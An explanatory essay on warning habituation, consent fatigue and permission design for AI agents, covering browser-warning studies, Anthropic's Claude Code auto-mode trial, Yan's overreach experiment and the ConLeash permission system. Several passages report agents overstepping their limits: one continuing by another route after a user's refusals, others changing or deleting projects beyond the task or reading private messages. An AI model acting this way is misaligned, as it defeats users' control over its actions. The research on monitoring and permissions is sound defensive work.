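Habituation is the weakening of attention to something seen repeatedly. It is involuntary, and people may not notice it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner for five consecutive days, looking at computer warnings mixed with ordinary screens. Each warning appeared four times a day. Brain activity in response to the warnings fell, and people's eyes rested on fewer points, both within a session and over the week. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

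Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time, for instance by turning red or jiggling, and attention to these fell more slowly. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) had already found this with 25 people in a scanner and confirmed it by tracking the mouse movements of 80 people at their own computers.

People who look less at a familiar warning may still decide well, because they may recognise it without reading it again. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but presented as somebody else's. The students first had to pass a quiz on which four permissions to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The researchers also warned them that they might lose course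 credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.

At first the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, while those who saw changing designs refused 76%. Poor comprehension cannot explain this decline, because the students had passed the quiz and, in a survey at the end, still rated their concern about the risky permissions at about 6 out of 7. Both groups saw the same kinds of permission and faced the same consequences, so the 21-point gap between them must come from the appearance of the warnings. The smaller decline among students who saw changing designs may mean that these designs don't prevent habituation entirely, or that the students noticed nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app.

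The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so they had little reason to be tired of deciding. Consent fatigue, a decline in care from being asked to decide too often, is a separate problem from habituation. It can affect people even when every request looks new. Changing the colour of a prompt may reduce habituation, but the user still has to make the same number of decisions.

People can also be habituated to a prompt they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) describes three experiments in which habituation to everyday notifications spread to security warnings that resembled them. This may happen even if the person can consciously tell the two apart. A traveller who dismisses dozens of phone notifications every day may therefore pay little attention even to the first request from her new assistant, if it looks like those notifications.

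### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Browser warnings provide the largest body of evidence on what people do outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites. They continued past 33.0% of warnings in Firefox, and 70.2% in Chrome, that the browser could not confirm a site's identity.

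These figures show that people ignore a much smaller share of warnings in everyday use than is commonly believed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), for example, write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users click through more than 90% of identity warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies did find rates that high.

One likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of warning is how often they are right. Warnings of malicious software and fraud were almost always correct, while an identity warning often meant only that someone had set up the site badly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false identity warning. A student who has seen the same warning on her university library's website ten times without harm has good reason to ignore it the eleventh time. In Chrome,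 47% of the people who continued had decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds.

Some of those who continued were still thinking about what they were doing. Firefox's option to remember the exception permanently was ticked by default, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time, apparently because they wanted to visit the site once without trusting it for good.

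Whether a prompt is worth reading depends on the stakes as well as the number of false alarms. Suppose that reading one properly takes ten seconds and always reveals any danger, and that one prompt in 10,000 would cost the user $100. Reading then saves her one cent per prompt on average, or $3.60 an hour, so most people would be right not to bother. If the same rare mistake cost $5,000, reading would save $180 an hour. The provider could change this calculation by no longer asking about actions that are almost certainly harmless, or by making mistakes less costly, but not by making the prompt brighter.

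### Reading without understanding

Paying attention would not have been enough for most of the Android users either. Felt, Ha and colleagues gave their survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 people answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard, 21% of all answers were correct, though 53% included at least one correct option. People who said they had looked at the permissions for their last download did better than the others, who scored 19%, but still scored only 30%.

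Many of the mistakes were understandable. The permission "directly call phone numbers" appeared under a much larger heading, "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly answered that the app could place phone calls, but 32% thought it could charge purchases to their credit card, which they had probably inferred from the heading. The traveller would make a similar mistake if she saw "Budget: $500" in large letters and assumed it covered her hotel.

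Better warnings change what people do. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's identity warning in short, plain sentences, made the safe option a bright blue button and moved the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the new design, people heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%, which meant that millions more people a month chose the safe option. The researchers also wanted people to understand the threat, but they say they failed to achieve this. In short surveys with 7,537 responses, the new text slightly improved understanding of the threat's source, but overall comprehension stayed low, as it did for other browsers' warnings.

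The design clearly improved safety, but it did not produce informed decisions, because it led people to the right answer without explaining the question. That is acceptable when nearly everyone would want the same answer, as with a site that steals passwords. It does not work for a choice such as the size of a travel budget, because steering the traveller towards an answer does not reveal what she wants.

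### Designs that push people towards yes

A company can use the same techniques to obtain approvals that benefit it. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button labels that made it clear the decision was voluntary, reduced the share who consented. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more people blindly accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to accept anything similar. A company could therefore get more people to consent by copying the look of those screens.

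The design of a cookie notice affects how people respond to it. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left part of the screen than to one elsewhere. More of them accepted tracking when they had only two options than when they had to allow different uses of cookies separately. The visitors who saw two options are unlikely to have liked tracking more, so at least some of these approvals came from the design. Machuletz and Böhme (2019) point out in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* that a website may try to get as many approvals as possible, even if people then agree to more than they intended.

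Asking users to be more careful is a poor remedy for this, because the company can adjust its design faster than users can learn to resist it. The duties Solove proposes suit the problem better, since they apply to the company. Providers of agents face a similar temptation, because each refusal stops the agent's work and a user who has to refuse often may blame the product.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

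Most of the evidence on agents comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. Approval prompts are common in these agents. Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, and note that a single request to reorganise part of a program can trigger dozens. They argue that users turn into "OK-button machines", but did not measure this.

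Anthropic tested this in a trial of its coding agent Claude Code, published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behaviour mattered. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a language model decides whether each action may go ahead.

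The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their unsafe approval rate, the share of actions that people should refuse but approve, was therefore 86.4%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published figures one can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
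| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command and either could block it, together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People who review this badly add almost no protection beyond the check, but they would still give the impression that a human had reviewed the commands.

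Testers also got worse with time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. Either habituation or consent fatigue would produce such a decline. Vance and colleagues describe an older experiment with a similar result, in which people clicked through a rapid series of dialogs and only 14% immediately noticed when the text changed.

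However, the decline explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. Some may already have been in the habit of dismissing similar boxes, some may not have recognised the command as dangerous, and some may not have cared. The trial did not distinguish between these explanations, but the remedy depends on which is right. Showing fewer prompts would help if the main problem was fatigue, but not if testers could not understand the command.

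### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It published the trial in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for many customers from 14 August 2026. An agent that does not stop to ask for permission can work for longer, and Anthropic also reports in the announcement that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This interest does not make the numbers wrong, and the research company, not Anthropic, recorded the testers' answers. But the result would be stronger evidence if independent researchers had designed the study.

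The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. Testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, so they had less reason to pay attention than they would at their own desks. Akhawe and Felt describe the same problem in laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through. Two such studies found that 55% to 80% of people ignored a Firefox warning, but only 33% ignored a similar one in everyday use. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. The browser comparison suggests that developers with their own files at stake would catch more than 13.6%, but we can't estimate how many more from this trial.

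Because each tester saw only one planted command, the trial cannot show whether people become more careful after a narrow escape, or whether they catch some kinds of danger much more often than others. Some of the drop from 17% to 5% over the session may reflect who was still being tested rather than a change in any one person. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and people who reach their fiftieth prompt may be those who click fastest.

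The announcement also gives no figure for how many safe commands the testers or the check refused in the trial. A check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangers but be useless. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions beyond what the person had asked for. Anthropic concedes there that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The trial suggests that few people do so, but it does not show that careful review is worthless.

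Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the trial and doesn't come from an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

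Even with these reservations, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the trial's weaknesses to explain fully. If real developers did three times as well as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. It is less clear what this means for other kinds of agent, because a shell command can be hard to read even for a programmer, while anyone who looks can understand a $900 payment to an unknown company.

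### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's announcement also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier article. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says the high rate suggests many users click without reviewing. Other writers treat similar figures as evidence of rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without a review that could have changed the decision. But careful reviewers would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

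The overall approval rate depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, U the unsafe approval rate, and L the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the person approves. Then:

approval rate = d × U + (1 − d) × L

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and that two reviewers each refuse 1% of the safe ones. One reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and the other catches 13.6%, the same share as the testers in the trial.

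| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts approved, of 10 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Safe prompts approved, of 990 | 980.1 | 980.1 |
| Overall approval rate | 98.1% | 98.9% |

The careless reviewer lets through more than eight times as many dangerous actions as the careful one, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. Both could also approve exactly 97% of prompts if the careful reviewer refused 2.1% of the safe ones and the careless reviewer refused 2.9%. Even someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would match Anthropic's figure, but would catch only 3% of the dangerous ones.

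The figure would be more informative if dangerous prompts were common. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, a person who refused only 30 prompts must have approved at least 70 dangerous ones. So an approval rate is informative only with an estimate of how many prompts people should have refused. Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than single actions needs the same caution, because the plans may have been worse.

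Approval rates also depend on how often the software repeats a request. Akhawe and Felt imagined someone who left one website after seeing a warning but visited another nine times despite its warning. Chrome warned her on every visit, so she ignored nine warnings out of ten, or 90%. Firefox saved her exception after the first visit, so the same behavior counted as ignoring one warning out of two, or 50%. An agent that asks again about every routine command will record a higher approval rate than one that saves the user's answer, even if the user is equally careful with both.

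Detecting rubber-stamping requires observing what people do when they should refuse a request. Anthropic's trial did this, despite its weaknesses, so the 13.6% figure is much more informative than the 97% figure.

### What software practitioners report

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who work with coding agents how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

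These answers are compatible with the testers' much worse performance, because someone can read a command carefully without seeing that it is dangerous, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most. The answers are also self-reports. In the Android study, the self-reported and observed rates were both about 17%, but Felt, Ha and colleagues had asked about one recent download, which is easier to report accurately than a general habit.

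Many practitioners said that they examine some requests more carefully than others. 76.6% said they do so when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. About a third look mainly at the file that the request names. Several interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can do little damage. This is often a sensible way to save effort, and people who do it would approve many requests quickly while still examining the ones that matter. But it works only if dangerous requests look unusual at a glance. For example, someone who checks only the file name will miss a harmful command that names a familiar file.

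Participants also described habituation and fatigue. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request, and a different interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Deadlines made the problem worse. One developer with three hours to deliver some work said they would not read anything and would just test the result.

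Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A developer who has allowed forty file changes in a row may trust the agent with her files, or she may have been in a hurry. If she approved them carelessly and the software then stops asking, it is following a rule that she never considered.

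## Does one approval in advance work better than many small ones?

The developer who allowed forty file changes in a hurry could have decided beforehand what the agent may do with her files. A standing rule like this, or a contract like the traveller's three clauses, replaces many small approvals with one large one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the approval of single actions as already strained by fatigue, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative. But a larger decision is harder to get right, and standing rules did worse than prompts in a recent experiment that compared the two.

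### Reasons to decide in advance

Some agents act too fast for a person to approve each action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for a foundation that sets standards for online identity, gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it earns the most clicks. The agent might pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds in hundreds of calls within seconds. The analyst could instead set a total budget and a list of approved targets beforehand.

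A prompt also tends to arrive when the user is busy with something else and wants the result. Someone who sets a rule before the work starts can take her time and ask a colleague. She may rush through a setup screen too, but she only has to concentrate once.

Software then applies the rule to the four-hundredth action as it did to the first. A refusal at a prompt covers much less. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected the limit he had tried to set. A rule can forbid an outcome by any route if its author writes it that way. The traveller's deletion clause names a single tool, so it does not forbid deletion by other means.

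### How an advance decision goes wrong

If the traveller gives approval in advance, she has to decide about "spending money" in general, which covers the taxi she asked for and purchases she has not thought of, as well as the $25 lounge pass she would decide about at a prompt. South sees a conflict between such broad approval and the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task needs. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a flexible agent will need, so people tend to grant too much. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed other projects, which was within its permissions but beyond the task. In their survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

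Permissions can also remain in force after they are no longer needed. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, one of the commercial products they tried, a new session starts without the old permissions, but an old session keeps them if the user returns to it. They found no way to withdraw access to a folder permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

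Removing a permission may not end the access it gave, even when the "remove" button works. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, two permissions can cover the same month of a calendar, so a user who removes one has not necessarily ended the access. She has to keep track of such overlaps herself. The problem is worse when an agent passes part of its authority to other agents, because a withdrawal may not reach them. South suggests permissions that expire after a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage even if a withdrawal arrives late.

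### A simulated day under three designs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared standing rules with two alternatives. The participants were 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, with no real money or accounts. Eleven actions belonged to the tasks that the participant had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

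- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight through and sending ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

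| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more overreach actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all requested actions and felt about equally in control.

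The rules did so little because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. Only 26 rules settled anything in advance, 16 of them with "never" and 10 with "allow". Between them, the 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
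| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 (90%) when the prompt appeared. "Ask" is therefore a less cautious compromise between "allow" and "never" than it seems, because it postpones the decision to the moment that an advance rule was supposed to avoid.

The breadth of the categories may explain some of the "ask" rules, but not those on private information. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice there. In the private information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not know what would come up that day, and may have wanted to decide later. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to a question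 about an overreaching action before the day began, but then set an "ask" rule. When the prompt came, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

### How much weight Yan's result can bear

Yan randomly assigned the first 100 people to the three designs, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to bring its size closer to the others. The later recruits might have differed from the rest, but the result also holds among the first 100, where the standing-rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved every action. Only 16 of those 100 people had standing rules, and the confidence interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

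The approval rates at the prompt are harder to compare, because the other two groups saw prompts for all seven overreach actions, while people with standing rules saw only those that their own "ask" rules sent to them. People who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused those prompts too, so leaving them out raises the group's approval rate. That may account for part of the gap between 66.8% and 40.3%, but probably not all of it. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 31 saw the prompt for the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. The main result, the 20.1 points, does not have this problem because it counts every overreach action whether or not a prompt appeared.

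Yan cannot say why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed that requests that reached them had already passed some check, but that is a guess.

The session took about 11 minutes, which probably favoured the prompts. Nobody saw more than 18, while in Anthropic's trial of coding agents the testers did worst after 50 or more. Because the study covered only one short day, it also missed some of the time that rules can save. People with standing rules spent about 98 of their 129 seconds answering prompts, so writing the rules took roughly half a minute, and they would not have to write them again the next day. But the study was also too short to test what happens when rules become outdated.

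An action can also overreach without doing harm. All 31 people with standing rules who saw the request to call the airport approved it, and some may have thought the call was a good idea. A person who reads "add $12 travel insurance" and says yes has arguably extended the task. Her approval may be better informed than a general rule about "spending money" that she wrote an hour earlier.

So the study mostly tested "ask". It provides much less evidence about a contract that settles cases, like the traveller's. Her budget clause would never return a decision to her, but it would also let the assistant buy both the insurance and the lounge pass without asking, and none of her three clauses stops it from reading private messages. To prevent actions like these, she would need narrower rules or some prompts.

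Enforcing those rules also requires software that can identify which actions they cover. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment, but separately tested a language model that sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions. Under a "never" rule, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Why people reject plans

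A plan covers more than a single action but less than a standing contract. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests, and it takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

A developer may reject a plan because it uses a library that her team avoids, or because reading it made her realise that she wanted a different feature. Nothing has been built yet, so she loses little by changing her mind. A permission request covers only one command, and if she dislikes the way the work is going she can say so later. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach. Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans. If 36 of every 39 rejected plans were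 merely unsuitable, users would have rejected 3% of plans for safety reasons, the same rate at which they refused single requests for any reason.

A plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose that a user objects to any given step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, and rejects a plan if she objects to at least one step. For a plan with 16 steps, the probability of rejection is

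1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

which is Anthropic's figure, although this user examines each step of a plan no more carefully than a single request. Real objections are not independent, and plans vary in length, but the example shows that the gap need not come from greater care.

The 39% figure suggests that many people treat a plan as a real choice, but it isn't evidence that they would notice one dangerous step among sixteen.

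Users can also approve a plan in stages. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate points with a single confirmation at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate confirmation, and 81% of participants preferred it. Catching an early mistake before the end can keep it from spoiling the later steps. However, these results concern speed and preference, not protection against overreach.

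### The rules that people save

When people approve actions in advance, they often approve far too much. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had by June 2026 written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allow, for example, any command beginning with "python". Anthropic counts such rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, send them to a stranger or start other programs.

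62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's automated check suspends the very broad rules while it is running, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as she switches to another mode, perhaps months after she wrote them.

These users and Yan's participants made opposite choices, probably for related reasons. Participants in a short simulation could keep every decision open without much effort. Developers who face dozens of prompts a day want them to stop, and the quickest way to stop them is a rule that covers everything. Neither group ended up with a limit that separates the actions they want from those they don't. Such a limit takes effort to write, so several researchers have tried to derive it from decisions people make anyway.

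### From one answer to a bounded rule

Software could learn a person's preferences from her past answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts later decisions this way, but concedes that a complete system would also need to let users correct it and withdraw permissions. The predictions will be less reliable if the past answers were careless. ConLeash, a system that sits between the agent and its tools, instead asks the user how broadly each answer should apply (Li, Khabra and colleagues, *Options, Not Clicks*, 2026).

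Suppose that the travel assistant wants to read the file flight.pdf in a folder called Lisbon on the traveller's laptop. A language model first describes the call by four labels:

φ = ⟨input, destination, sensitivity, effects⟩

The input is where the data come from, here one exact file. The destination is where they go, here the agent's context, which is the text the model is currently working with. The data are not sensitive, and the call only reads them. Other calls may write or delete data, or run programs.

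ConLeash can compare two such descriptions because each label has an order from narrow to broad. For places on the laptop it is

exact file ⊑ parent folder ⊑ whole computer

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". Similarly, the internal network is narrower than the public internet. One set of effects is no broader than another if the second contains all of it, so permission to read and write also covers reading alone. Permission for harmless data does not cover sensitive data. A saved rule φ′ covers a new call φ only if the call is no broader on any of the four labels:

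φ ⊑ φ′ exactly when input ⊑ input′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

No rule covers the first call, so ConLeash asks the traveller. Besides allowing it once, she can allow reading this file, any file in the folder, or files in a wider area. She chooses the folder. ConLeash saves the rule ⟨parent folder, agent's context, not sensitive, {read}⟩ together with the folder's actual path, since the labels alone would fit other folders too. From then on it checks every call against this rule:

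| Later call | Label that goes beyond the rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read hotel.pdf in the Lisbon folder | None | Goes ahead |
| Read a tax return in another folder | Input | Asks |
| Email hotel.pdf to the hotel | Destination | Asks |
| Read a passport scan in the Lisbon folder | Sensitivity | Asks |
| Delete hotel.pdf | Effects | Asks |

If the traveller had clicked an ordinary "always allow" button for a file tool that can read and delete, the assistant could also have read the tax return and deleted the hotel booking. Each new question ConLeash asks is about a specific step beyond what she has already accepted, and her answer becomes another bounded rule. If several saved rules cover a call, the narrowest one applies, and if the narrowest rules conflict, ConLeash asks her.

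The traveller can also state absolute bans in ordinary language, such as "never send my passport to anyone". A language model translates the ban into a formal rule, which overrides every permission. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through later steps, so if the assistant compresses the passport scan into an archive, the archive counts as sensitive too.

Checking a call against the rules is a deterministic calculation, but a language model supplies the labels. If the model labels the passport scan harmless, the assistant may read it under the folder rule without asking. The rules also have no expiry dates, so the traveller cannot allow something "for today", and the Lisbon rule will remain after the trip.

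### How well ConLeash works

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls totaling 3,538 steps. It made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps. It let through 98.3% of the calls that stayed within earlier permissions and caught 99.4% of those it should have blocked or asked the user about. However, a language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the right answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. A high score therefore means the software labels calls and applies its rules as designed, though users might have drawn the limits elsewhere.

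The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. These contained 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission, of which ConLeash caught 278. An ordinary "always allow" button would have caught none, and the automated check in Claude Code stopped six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that check, because it looks for dangerous actions and most of these calls are not dangerous. But some still matter. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. ConLeash flagged the deletion, while the automated check allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

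Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and a conventional screen with the buttons "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional screen. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. Participants also wrote 48 bans in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly. The failures came from vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

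People readily adopted bounded rules, which is encouraging after Yan's study, in which participants avoided committing themselves. But the sample was small and came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 participants used AI agents at least daily. They may also have accepted the rules just to make the prompts stop, since 13 of them said before the study that they sometimes clicked "Always Allow" for that reason. Doing this is less harmful with ConLeash because the resulting permission is narrower, so the design is safer whether or not people understand the rule.

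The researchers measured understanding only by how far participants agreed with the statement "I understood what I was authorizing when I clicked the option." They did not ask participants to predict what a rule would allow. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for ConLeash and 4 for the conventional screen, which had an "Always Allow" button. But when the researchers later described four cases in which an "Always Allow" permission let an agent do something its user had not intended, most participants said in each case that they had not expected it.

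## Do people understand contracts and consent forms?

Nobody tested whether ConLeash's users understood the rules they accepted as well as they thought they did. Researchers have studied that question for decades with software licences, privacy policies and consent forms for medical trials.

A text meant to inform people can fail because they never open it, because they read it without understanding it, or because they understand it and do what they would have done anyway.

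### Contracts that almost nobody opens

People who buy software online can often first read the licence agreement, which sets out what they may do with the product and what the seller owes them if it fails. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

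The researchers used browsing records instead of self-reports. Households had agreed to install a program that recorded every page they visited, according to a 2009 working paper with the same main title, which covers fewer companies. The researchers counted a licence as viewed if someone kept it open for at least one second, yet people viewed one in only 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. The median viewing time was 29 seconds, while an average licence would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. People were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious, so not reading was at least partly a judgement about whom to trust.

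*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Expertise doesn't help much either. In a small survey of computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the EU, fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited (cited in Behavioural Insights Team, *Improving consumer comprehension*, 2019).

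In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment for access. These clauses were missed by 98% of participants, and 93% accepted the terms. The few who refused had spent a minute and a half longer on the terms.

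The traveller's three clauses would fit on the approval screen, so she could hardly avoid seeing them. But the definition of "payment" cost her $70, and almost nobody will open it if the provider puts it behind a link.

### Sentences that people cannot follow

In *Objection* (2022), Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson studied what makes contracts hard to read. According to MIT News, they compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers, and listed the features that were much more common in the contracts. They then gave non-lawyers passages that had the same meaning, written with and without these features.

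Long definitions in the middle of a sentence, which linguists call centre-embedding, reduced understanding the most, because the reader has to remember how the sentence began until the definition ends. Rare words, such as "lessee" for "tenant", also made the passages harder to understand. The passive voice and unusual capitals did not, although the law sometimes requires capitals to make a clause conspicuous.

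A lawyer might write the traveller's budget clause like this: "Payments (meaning sums transferred by the assistant through the payment tool, and excluding any charge falling due at the traveller's accommodation) shall not exceed $500." Without the embedded definition, it becomes: "The assistant can pay up to $500 through the payment tool. A hotel bill that you pay at check-in does not count towards the $500." The second version is just as precise, and it puts the surprising exclusion in its own sentence.

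Plain language improves recall of contracts, but only modestly. MIT News reports in *Even lawyers don't like legalese* that non-lawyers could recall about 38% of what they had read in legal language and 45% to 50% of the plain version. Lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal version and just over half of the plain one. Plain language therefore brought non-lawyers up to roughly the level of lawyers reading a normal contract, but they still forgot about half of what they read. Recall matters less for an agent contract if the user can reread it, but *What did I sign?*, a conference paper, reports that legal language also impairs comprehension, and that people with less language experience understand less.

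### What patients understand, and what helps

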